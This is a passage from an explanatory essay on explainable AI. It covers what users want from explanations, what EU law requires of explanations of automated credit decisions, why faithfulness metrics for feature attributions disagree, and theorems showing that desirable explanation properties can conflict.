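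The two groups' overall priorities also differed. For adjusting a system, crowd workers rated personalization at 4.09, while experts rated it at 2.94. For making decisions, experts ranked interactivity first, at 4.29, while crowd workers ranked it seventh, at 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers a suitable explanation to one they have to question. They also warn that the groups may have understood the two criteria differently. They found no significant evidence that changing the purpose affected the two groups' priorities differently.

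Compactness came last overall among the crowd workers, at 2.98, and ninth among the experts, which is surprising given how many lists of properties include some form of brevity. Both groups cared much more about comprehensibility, which a short explanation does not guarantee. Translucence and uncertainty ranked near the top for almost every purpose, although Liao and colleagues found that few explanation methods provided either.

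These results are opinions. Participants imagined a purpose and rated descriptions of qualities, and nobody tested whether explanations with the preferred qualities helped anyone. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the small samples. Participants could also rate all twelve criteria as very important, so they did not have to choose between them. Liao and colleagues conclude that people would accept some loss of faithfulness when assessing what an AI can do. But the expert they quote in support said only that leaving out some details might help newcomers. That is a reason to accept a less complete explanation, but not a false one.

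None of the six purposes quite matches that of the refused loan applicant, who wants to contest someone else's decision. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to weight the scores of explanation methods for each purpose, but this purpose has no ratings. European law does set a standard for it.

### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not sufficiently explained the assessment. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which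 ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU noted that the translations of "meaningful" differ. The Dutch version uses a word for useful and the Romanian a word for relevant, while the English word can mean that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

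An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed requiring Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

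The CJEU took a different approach, ruling that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation is mainly meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

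This standard draws on both sides of the philosophical dispute. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so it must be true of the system, whoever reads it. It must also be intelligible, which depends on the reader, and its purpose comes from the right to contest the decision. A full printout of the procedure would therefore fail, and so would a simple account that did not match it. The CJEU said that if Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK, the company would have to explain the difference.

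The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which a change in CK's data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the ruling doesn't specify how many changes a company has to describe, or which ones. The lender in the loan example could truthfully say that a longer credit history would have brought approval. The applicant would then learn nothing about the utilization figure, although correcting it would also have been enough.

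Companies can't avoid explaining a decision by citing trade secrets. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. If a company believes that the information it would have to provide contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge and an applicant may therefore receive different accounts of the same decision.

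The GDPR provision on automated decisions covers those "based solely on automated processing". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions that a human makes using an AI system's output. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system, not its developer, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk.

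Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for listed uses such as credit assessment. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains no exception for it.

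The practical effect of Article 86 is less certain. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems until December 2027. Article 111 could limit Article 86 for longer. Read literally, it exempts organisations using high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but a private lender that kept its old scoring model might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. It could still have to give one under the GDPR if the model made the decision by itself.

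## Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers agree more widely on faithfulness than on any other property of explanations. But checking whether an explanation is faithful requires choosing a formula, and different formulas can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This can happen even when the evaluator knows exactly how the model works and makes no mistakes.

### Three formulas

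Shanklin and colleagues examine three established measures. Each involves changing the input and recording the effect on *s*, the model's score for its original output. For a refused loan, *s* is the risk score.

Yeh and colleagues proposed *infidelity* in 2019 as a measure for feature attributions. If *x* is the input, *φ* is the list of attribution numbers and *I* is a change to the input, then

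infidelity(*φ*) = average over *I* of ( *φ · I* − [ *s(x)* − *s(x − I)* ] )².

According to the attribution, the score should fall by *φ · I* when the evaluator subtracts *I* from the input. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the squared gap between the two, averaged over the changes the evaluator chooses to try, so lower is better.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the other two measures in 2020, for rationales that pick out words in a text. If *R* is the set of selected features, then

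sufficiency(*R*) = *s(x)* − *s(x* with only *R)*

comprehensiveness(*R*) = *s(x)* − *s(x* without *R)*.

Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the selected features remain. A small fall is good because it means those features were enough to support the output. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the selected features are removed. Here a large fall is good because it means the output depended on them. Evaluators can also apply both measures to an attribution by treating its top few features as the rationale.

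### The refused loan again

The refused applicant's 9.5 points consist of 4 for the short history and high utilization together, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. An evaluator removes a problem by replacing it with the corresponding value from the approved profile.

Suppose the notice has room for two reasons. The table compares three possible notices.

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
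|---|---|---|
| Short history and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history and high utilization | 4 | 5.5 |

Removing the short history and the delinquency takes 4 + 3 = 7 points off the score, while removing the delinquency and the inquiries takes off 5.5, so the lender should name the first pair if it judges explanations by comprehensiveness. But if those were the applicant's only two problems, the score would be 3, because a short history adds nothing without high utilization. The delinquency and the inquiries would add up to 5.5 by themselves, so they are the better pair by sufficiency. They also have the highest Shapley values, 3 and 2.5, compared with 2 for each of the other problems.

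Shanklin and colleagues give the sizes of the penalties, the Shapley values of 2, and the effect of correcting only the history or only the utilization. The other figures follow from these by arithmetic.

The two measures disagree because the short history is necessary for the 4-point penalty but not sufficient for it. Suppose instead that either problem alone caused the full 4-point penalty, and having both added nothing. Removing the short history would then not change the penalty, but keeping it would preserve the full 4 points. The results would be reversed. The delinquency and the inquiries would do better on comprehensiveness, and the short history and the delinquency would do better on sufficiency.

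On a traditional scorecard, each problem adds a fixed number of points, regardless of what else is on the record. Removing two problems therefore lowers the score by the same number of points as those two would add alone, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank notices of the same length in the same order. In the loan example, the conflict comes entirely from the interaction between history and utilization.

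Even on its own, infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on which changes the evaluator tries. One alternative to the Shapley values gives each problem the number of points that correcting it alone would take off, which is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. If the evaluator corrects one problem at a time, these numbers predict every result exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. If the evaluator corrects three at a time, the Shapley values still have an infidelity of 2, but the alternative has 8. If the evaluator corrects two at a time, both have an infidelity of about 2.7.

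*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found that researchers had measured faithfulness in several inequivalent ways. It also includes a test of whether attributions add up to the total difference in score. Shapley values always pass this test by definition, while the alternative fails because its attributions add up to 13.5 instead of 9.5.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that the three main measures can all conflict for a single prediction, so the invented loan model is not the only case of disagreement. They build a model with four on/off features and a score that never falls when a feature switches on. They compare three attributions for the same input, using the top two features of each as its rationale.

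| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur with real models.

### What a formula has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues break each measure into three choices:

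- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs the evaluator tries.
- *Assessment*: what counts as a good result for each one.
- *Aggregation*: how the evaluator combines the results into a single number.

They describe eight measures in these terms. Seven of them take an average over the comparisons, and faithfulness correlation calculates a correlation instead.

| Measure | What the evaluator does to the input | Good result |
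|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | makes any chosen set of changes | the attribution predicts how far the score falls |
| Faithfulness correlation | replaces random groups of features | groups with larger attributions produce larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | removes the selected features | the score falls a lot |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | replaces features in order, starting with the top-ranked | the score falls quickly |
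| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | adds noise to the top-ranked features | the score moves a lot in either direction |
| Sufficiency | removes everything except the selected features | the score stays high |
| Insertion | restores the top-ranked parts of a blurred picture | the score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | adds noise to all but the top-ranked features | the score barely moves |

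Small differences between these measures can matter. Comprehensiveness, for example, increases only when the score falls, while PGI increases equally whether the score falls or rises. A feature that counted strongly against the model's output could therefore raise an explanation's PGI and lower its comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". They take faithfulness to mean that an explanation's claims about a model are accurate, but it is often unclear what an explanation claims. A notice that lists two problems could mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they were enough to cause it. A 2 next to "high utilization" could mean that correcting it would take 2 points off the score, that 2 points is its fair share of the total, or only that it mattered less than the delinquency. The first of these three claims is false for the refused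 applicant, but the other two are defensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg made a related argument in 2021. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the pair called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes that people take it to describe. Under this proposal, an evaluator would have to find out how applicants interpret a refusal notice before choosing a formula. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the claim matters, but they would also consider the rules that apply to the explanation and the purposes it serves.

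### Different concepts or bad measurements

Researchers might instead disagree about the concept of faithfulness itself. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Subhash and colleagues define it in terms of the model's decision-making process and not just its behaviour. Someone who wants to know about the internal process could reject all eight measures in the table, since they use only the model's scores.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, so their conflicts can't come from rival concepts. This is true of those eight, but partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. Their scheme covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It leaves out methods that alter the model, such as ROAR, which removes the supposedly important features from the training data and retrains the model. The scheme therefore can't show whether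 researchers who use other kinds of measure share the same concept of faithfulness.

Another possibility is that all the measures target the same quantity but some measure it badly. The best-known source of error is that removing features can create unnatural inputs. A photograph with black squares over the bird's head is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the head mattered. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) describes how this affects a common test that deletes the top-ranked features one by one. An explanation method could get a good result by choosing features whose absence makes the picture look unnatural. The test can also underrate a good explanation when features overlap, because the model can rely on a similar feature that remains.

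But measurement error can't fully explain the disagreement. In the loan example, the score is an exact sum and every altered application is ordinary, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency still conflict. A better way of filling in missing features would not make them agree, because they measure different things. With real models, the same measure can give different results depending on how the evaluator fills in those features, and experiments suggest that this is a serious problem too.

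### Experiments on the measures themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ran one of the first careful tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and compared four explanation methods on 10,000 test pictures. They also included an edge detector, which should do badly because it ignores the classifier.

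The first test replaced each picture's pixels, from most to least important according to the explanation. The better the explanation, the faster the classifier's confidence should fall. Gradient⊙input scored best when the pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, scored best when they were replaced with random colours.

They then started with the least important pixels, so a better explanation should make the confidence fall more slowly. The ranking reversed, with the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and gradient⊙input last.

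Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons for the reversal. The first is a measurement problem. Edge detectors give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The second concerns what attribution values mean. SHAP and gradient⊙input give negative values to pixels that count as evidence against the label, and the test ranked the most negative pixels as the least important. An evaluator could reasonably have ranked the pixels closest to zero as the least important instead. Both diagnoses seem to explain part of the result.

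The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value in the experiment was 0.48. A method that does best on average may therefore not give the best explanation of a particular picture. Tomsett and colleagues used only one classifier and one dataset, and they present their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general finding about these measures.

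Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, studied the kind of data that lenders use. All six of them worked at the bank Capital One, and their five datasets included German credit records. They compared three explanation methods, each with four choices of reference values, along with some random explanations. They then ranked all of these by three measures:

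- *PGI*, as in the table above.
- *Ablation*, which changes features in order of importance and tracks how much worse the model performs.
- *Bottleneck distance*, which compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes of the others'.

They first tested the measures on a simple model for which they knew each feature's contribution. They started with correct explanations and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases. The scores should have got steadily worse, but only ablation's did. PGI may have failed partly because a feature's contribution in this model was its value multiplied by a fixed weight. Adding noise to a feature mainly reveals the weight, which is the same in every case, so PGI may not detect that an explanation belongs to a different case.

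On the other datasets, Barr and colleagues found "little consensus" between the rankings. But the disagreement looks milder in their list of the top three explanations for each dataset. PGI and ablation had the same top three in the same order for all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differed. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck distance has no built-in notion of faithfulness. It measures how similar an explanation method is to the others, so if most of the methods are bad, it will probably rank a bad one highly. PGI and ablation disagreed further down the rankings, but someone who only wanted the best method would have made the same choice with either.

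PGI also depended heavily on its settings. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, one choice of reference values did best when the evaluator added noise to up to 11 features, another with 12 to 41 and a third with more than 41. Barr and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing the number of features.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool that tests whether measures are reliable by adding noise to the input or to the model. If the noise is too slight to change the prediction, a reliable measure should rank explanation methods as it did before. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the explanations' scores should get worse.

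Faithfulness correlation did little better than chance on the first test. With three explanation methods and photographs from ImageNet, a method kept its rank about 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. With six methods and pictures of handwritten digits, the figure was 19 percent, compared with 17 percent by chance. In the same two settings, pixel-flipping, which changes pixels in order of importance, scored about 71 and 30 percent, and max-sensitivity, a measure of stability, scored about 93 and 80 percent.

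A reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. Hedström and colleagues demonstrated this with a fake measure that always returned the same scores. It passed the first test perfectly but failed the second, which is why they use both. They also found that two measures of faithfulness tended to respond to the tests more similarly than measures of different properties did, and they contrasted this with the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found. The findings are compatible because two measures can be unreliable in similar ways and still rank explanations differently.

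To test whether a measure is valid, researchers need to know the right explanation. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) used a transparent model to provide one and tested four measures, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation. Shanklin and colleagues quote its conclusion that such measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". This is good evidence of measurement error, but the approach works only if there is a single right explanation. People could still disagree about which two problems to name in the loan example, even though that model is also completely transparent.

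More recent experiments have found similar conflicts in language models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to explanations that language models wrote. On the ECQA dataset, the tests disagreed on 36 to 54 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, and on 48 percent on average. Two unrelated tests that each passed half of the explanations would disagree on 50 percent of them.

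*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features' activity. One measure was of how important each feature was, and another was of the direction of its effect. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was a modest 0.256 for importance and −0.054 for direction, and the latter was not significantly different from zero. A researcher who reported only the first figure would give a much better impression of SHAP than one who reported only the second.

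### What the law settles about refusal notices

Shanklin and colleagues think that the setting in which people use an explanation can help them choose between measures. Their test case is the notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit. In 2026, US regulators removed a provision about policies with discriminatory effects from the credit discrimination rules, but they kept the duty to give reasons.

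The official commentary on the rules requires the reasons to be accurate, so a lender may not give a plausible reason that played no part in the model's score, even if the applicant might find it helpful. The lender must also include every principal reason, but it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Infidelity is poorly suited to judging a notice without numbers, because such a notice doesn't predict how far the score would fall.

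The commentary gives two examples of methods for choosing the reasons, but doesn't require any particular method. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard, and neither covers the case where two factors matter only in combination.

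Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for more complex models in 2022, and the company later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved profile and names the factors with the highest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, the method is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation, so a lender that uses it has chosen a measure of faithfulness, perhaps without realising it.

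This method involves choosing an approved profile. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used an applicant who was better than most on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the applicant didn't qualify, not why they fell short of an excellent record. The first example in the commentary supports their view.

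That narrows the choice of profile but doesn't settle it. Suppose again that the lender accepts anyone up to 6 points above the original approved profile. A person with a short history and high utilization but no other problems would score 4 and be accepted. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's extra problems are the delinquency and the inquiries. A second person with a delinquency and several inquiries but a long history and low utilization would score 5.5 and also be accepted. Compared with the second person, the applicant's extra problems are the short history and the high utilization. Both people are near the pass mark, but the two comparisons lead to notices with no reasons in common. Averaging over many such people, as the commentary suggests, would make the result less arbitrary, but the result would then depend on who else had applied.

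The law also leaves open how to treat the interaction between history and utilization. Shapley values divide the 4 points between the two factors, which avoids counting the same points twice. This makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the score. But Congress also wanted the notices to help people improve their applications and find errors in their records. Utilization's Shapley value understates its importance for those purposes.

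Ranking factors by what would happen if the applicant corrected each one alone fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't recommend this ranking as a replacement for Shapley values. They argue that a lender using Shapley values still has to justify dividing the points and explain how the resulting notice helps the applicant.

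A lender also has to decide whether the notice should explain the score or the refusal. Correcting the short history and the delinquency would lower the score to 2.5, and correcting the delinquency and the inquiries would lower it to 4. With the cut-off at 6 points, either correction would lead to approval, and neither pair of factors would have caused a refusal on its own. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two notices differently when the evaluator looks at the score, but the notices tie on both measures when the evaluator looks only at the decision.

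This freedom matters because the lender usually makes these choices itself. It could send either notice and cite an established measure to support it. Either notice would also meet the requirement to name factors the lender actually scored.

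## Conflicts between desirable properties

Even if evaluators agreed on one formula for each property, a single explanation could not always score well on all of them. Some conflicts between properties are provable, so no method can avoid them under the stated definitions. Others are common but disappear with a simpler model or a better method. Subhash and colleagues discuss four pairs of properties that often conflict, but call each tension only "potential".

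### Two applicants on either side of a threshold

Suppose a lender's model uses three features and outputs *x₁* if *x₃* is above 0.5, and *x₂* otherwise. Two applicants are identical except that *x₃* is 0.49 for one and 0.51 for the other. For the applicant at 0.49, changing *x₁* doesn't affect the output and changing *x₂* by one unit changes it by one unit, so the faithful attributions to (*x₁*, *x₂*) are (0, 1). For the applicant at 0.51, they are (1, 0).

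If an evaluator changes either *x₁* or *x₂* by one unit, with each equally likely to be chosen, these attributions predict every result exactly, so their infidelity is 0. But the two applicants' attributions are √2 apart, while the applicants themselves are only 0.02 apart. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) measures instability as the largest ratio between these two distances among nearby inputs. Here the ratio is √2 / 0.02, or about 71. For applicants at 0.4999 and 0.5001 it would be about 7,071, and it grows without limit as the gap between the applicants shrinks.

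The lender could make the explanations perfectly stable by giving both applicants the same one, (0.5, 0.5). Each prediction would then be wrong by half a unit, so the infidelity would be 0.5² = 0.25. The lender could also accept some instability to reduce the infidelity.

| Attributions at 0.49 and 0.51 | Infidelity | Change in explanation per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 71 |
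| (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) | 0.0625 | 35 |
| (0.5, 0.5) for both | 0.25 | 0 |

The compromise halves the jump with a quarter of the infidelity. No pair of attributions has a zero in both columns, because only (0, 1) and (1, 0) have zero infidelity.

This conflict comes from explaining each applicant separately with one number per feature. The sentence "the output is *x₁* if *x₃* is above 0.5, and *x₂* otherwise" is faithful, short and the same for both applicants. As Subhash and colleagues point out, a global explanation does not vary with the input, so it can't be unstable in this sense. But a large network rarely has a global explanation that anyone could read.

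### When stability is still worth wanting

An applicant who wants to know how this model treated them should get the unstable explanation. The stable one would present *x₁* and *x₂* as equally important for both applicants, which is false in each case, and would hide the threshold. Liao and colleagues note that stability can conflict with faithfulness when the model's decisions are unstable.

Often, though, the instability comes from the explanation method. Subhash and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations changed more rapidly than the model's output did. Removing that kind of instability need not reduce faithfulness. A common remedy is smoothing, which averages the explanations of many slightly altered versions of the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing increases faithfulness under certain assumptions, but Bansal and colleagues found that it can reduce faithfulness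 drastically.

Stability also matters to someone who will apply an explanation to a slightly different case. For example, a rejected loan applicant who follows the lender's advice will have a different record by the time they reapply. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) discusses this use of explanations, as well as their use in judging whether a model will work on new data. Liao and colleagues mention an argument that stability is important for anyone who wants to learn about true patterns in the world, not just about the model.

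### Completeness and weak dependence

Three theorems show that certain properties conflict for every possible attribution method. The earliest, from *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), concerns piecewise-linear models, which divide the possible inputs into regions and apply one linear formula in each. Many neural networks are piecewise linear.

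Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method giving one number per feature can have both *weak dependence* and *completeness* for piecewise-linear models in general. Weak dependence means that the attributions within a linear region depend only on that region's formula, not on where in the region the input lies. Completeness, in their broad sense, means that someone could work out the model's output from the attributions and the input.

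The proof works by counting. A linear formula for *D* features has *D* + 1 numbers (*D* weights and a constant), but an attribution has only *D*. Two different formulas must therefore share an attribution, so the attribution isn't enough to tell which formula's output is correct. For example, 3*x₁* + *x₂* + 10 and 3*x₁* + *x₂* + 20 have the same gradient, (3, 1). The proof tacitly assumes that attributions vary continuously with the formula. Without that assumption, a method could encode *D* + 1 numbers in *D* by interleaving their digits, but the resulting attribution would be unreadable to people.

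Integrated Gradients is complete, so it must violate weak dependence. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a model that computes *x₁* + 3*x₂* when both features are at most 1, and 3*x₁* + *x₂* when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), even though *x₁* has three times the effect of *x₂* at both points. The ranking reverses because a larger share of the line to the nearer point lies in the region where *x₂* has the greater effect.

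The theorem has exceptions. If the formulas have no constants, the plain gradient has both properties, as in this example, where the gradient at (4, 4) is (3, 1) and 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 gives the correct output of 16. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose *full-gradients*, which also assign a number to each constant inside the network. Full-gradients have both properties but contain many more numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret also combine them into a single heat map, which is not guaranteed to have both properties.

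### Completeness and "what if" questions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can't reliably predict what would happen if a feature changed a little, which many users want to know. Completeness here means only that the attributions add up to the difference in output from a baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

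Consider a model whose risk score depends only on income. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 50, and the baseline applicant, who earns £60,000, scores 40. Linearity and completeness together force the method to give income an attribution of 50 − 40 = 10 and every other feature 0. The scores at other incomes don't affect these attributions. The score might fall steadily between £30,000 and £60,000 in one model, but climb to 60 at £35,000 before falling to 40 in another. Both models would get the same attributions, even though a £5,000 raise would lower the applicant's risk score in the first and increase it in the second.

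The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with both by adjusting what it does further away. They assume that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that part of the baseline lies outside this nearby range. They also assume that the possible models include ones with the chosen behaviour nearby and a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere, which holds for moderately large neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. The success rates they can guarantee for the two behaviours add up to at most 100 percent, which flipping a coin also achieves.

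A guarantee has to cover the worst possible model, and trained models might be easier to explain. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients around the input) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

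The theorem leaves several options. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, an evaluator can skip the attribution and query the model directly. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90 percent of the models that are sensitive to a 5 percent change, with no false alarms, if the output can't change too steeply. A lender could run that many queries, but an applicant usually has no access to the model. The theorem also doesn't make SHAP's numbers wrong as shares of the difference from the baseline.

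### Recourse and stability

A refused applicant usually wants *recourse*, a change they could make that would get a better result. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method *recourse sensitive* if its attributions point towards a sufficient improvement in the result whenever the user can reach one. They call it *robust* if it is continuous, meaning that its attributions don't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both.

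Their conditions are mild. The user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and some change in output would satisfy a user who isn't already satisfied. The user must also be free to move along some line of possible inputs that is longer than the maximum distance the user can move.

The model *f(x) = x²*, which has one feature, illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Moving right by 2 raises the output by 4*x* + 4, which is enough if *x* is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left is enough if *x* is at most 0.75. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work.

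Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects portraits if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The user can fix a rejected picture by lightening or darkening the background. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat attribution maps that didn't show either solution.

Counterfactual explanations avoid this failure but are not always continuous. In the refused loan example, the applicant can get approval by correcting either the short history or the high utilization. If a method recommends whichever is closer to its threshold, two applicants with almost the same record could receive completely different advice. Fokkema and colleagues would accept this, because they consider recourse the main goal and robustness secondary. They also warn against dismissing such jumps as rare. Exact ties between the two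 options may be few, but every applicant near one has a neighbour who gets different advice.

Some models can have both properties. The accepted inputs form a convex region if every mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted. Each refused applicant then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves smoothly as the applicant's record changes. A scorecard that uses a weighted sum of continuous features satisfies this condition. The loan model doesn't, because it may accept both a long history with high utilization and a short history with low utilization but refuse a mixture of the two.

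Another solution is to give people all their options. A notice that listed both corrections would not switch abruptly from one to the other, though it would be longer. Fokkema and colleagues suggest such set-valued explanations but leave the details to future work.

### Stability when the lender retrains its model

A more recent theorem concerns a different kind of stability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear, or strongly correlated with each other, no ranking of them by overall importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random starting point, and complete if it ranks every feature.

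If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, two training runs may produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to place the feature each model relies on more above the other, so the order differs between the models. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't leave the two features tied, so no ranking can have all three properties in this case. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

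One solution is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models and report features as tied when the average can't separate them. This suits someone who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less useful to an applicant who was refused a loan, because the lender used only one model. If that model relied on income and not on another feature, reporting the two as tied would misdescribe the decision.

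### Coverage and compactness

An explanation that accounts for more of a model usually has to be longer. One exception is a model simple enough to read, which can serve as its own short and complete explanation. For larger models, the practical question is how much readers lose when a designer shortens the explanation.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) explained a music recommender to 17 people, none with a background in computer science. They varied the explanation's *soundness* (its truth) separately from its *completeness* (how much of the system it describes), and each participant received one of four versions. The recommender found 15 people with taste similar to the participant's, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions.

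| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of why the song was chosen | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | a sample of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium, medium | one tree trained to imitate them | 10 | yes | no |
| High, low | a sample of the real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low, high | an imitation using a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

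Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, said after each one why they thought the system had chosen it, and answered questions at the end. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score out of 10.

The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. Instead, participants with the fullest explanation got three of the top four scores, and most of those with the medium version scored among the lowest. Only people with the fullest explanation correctly described how the system selected songs.

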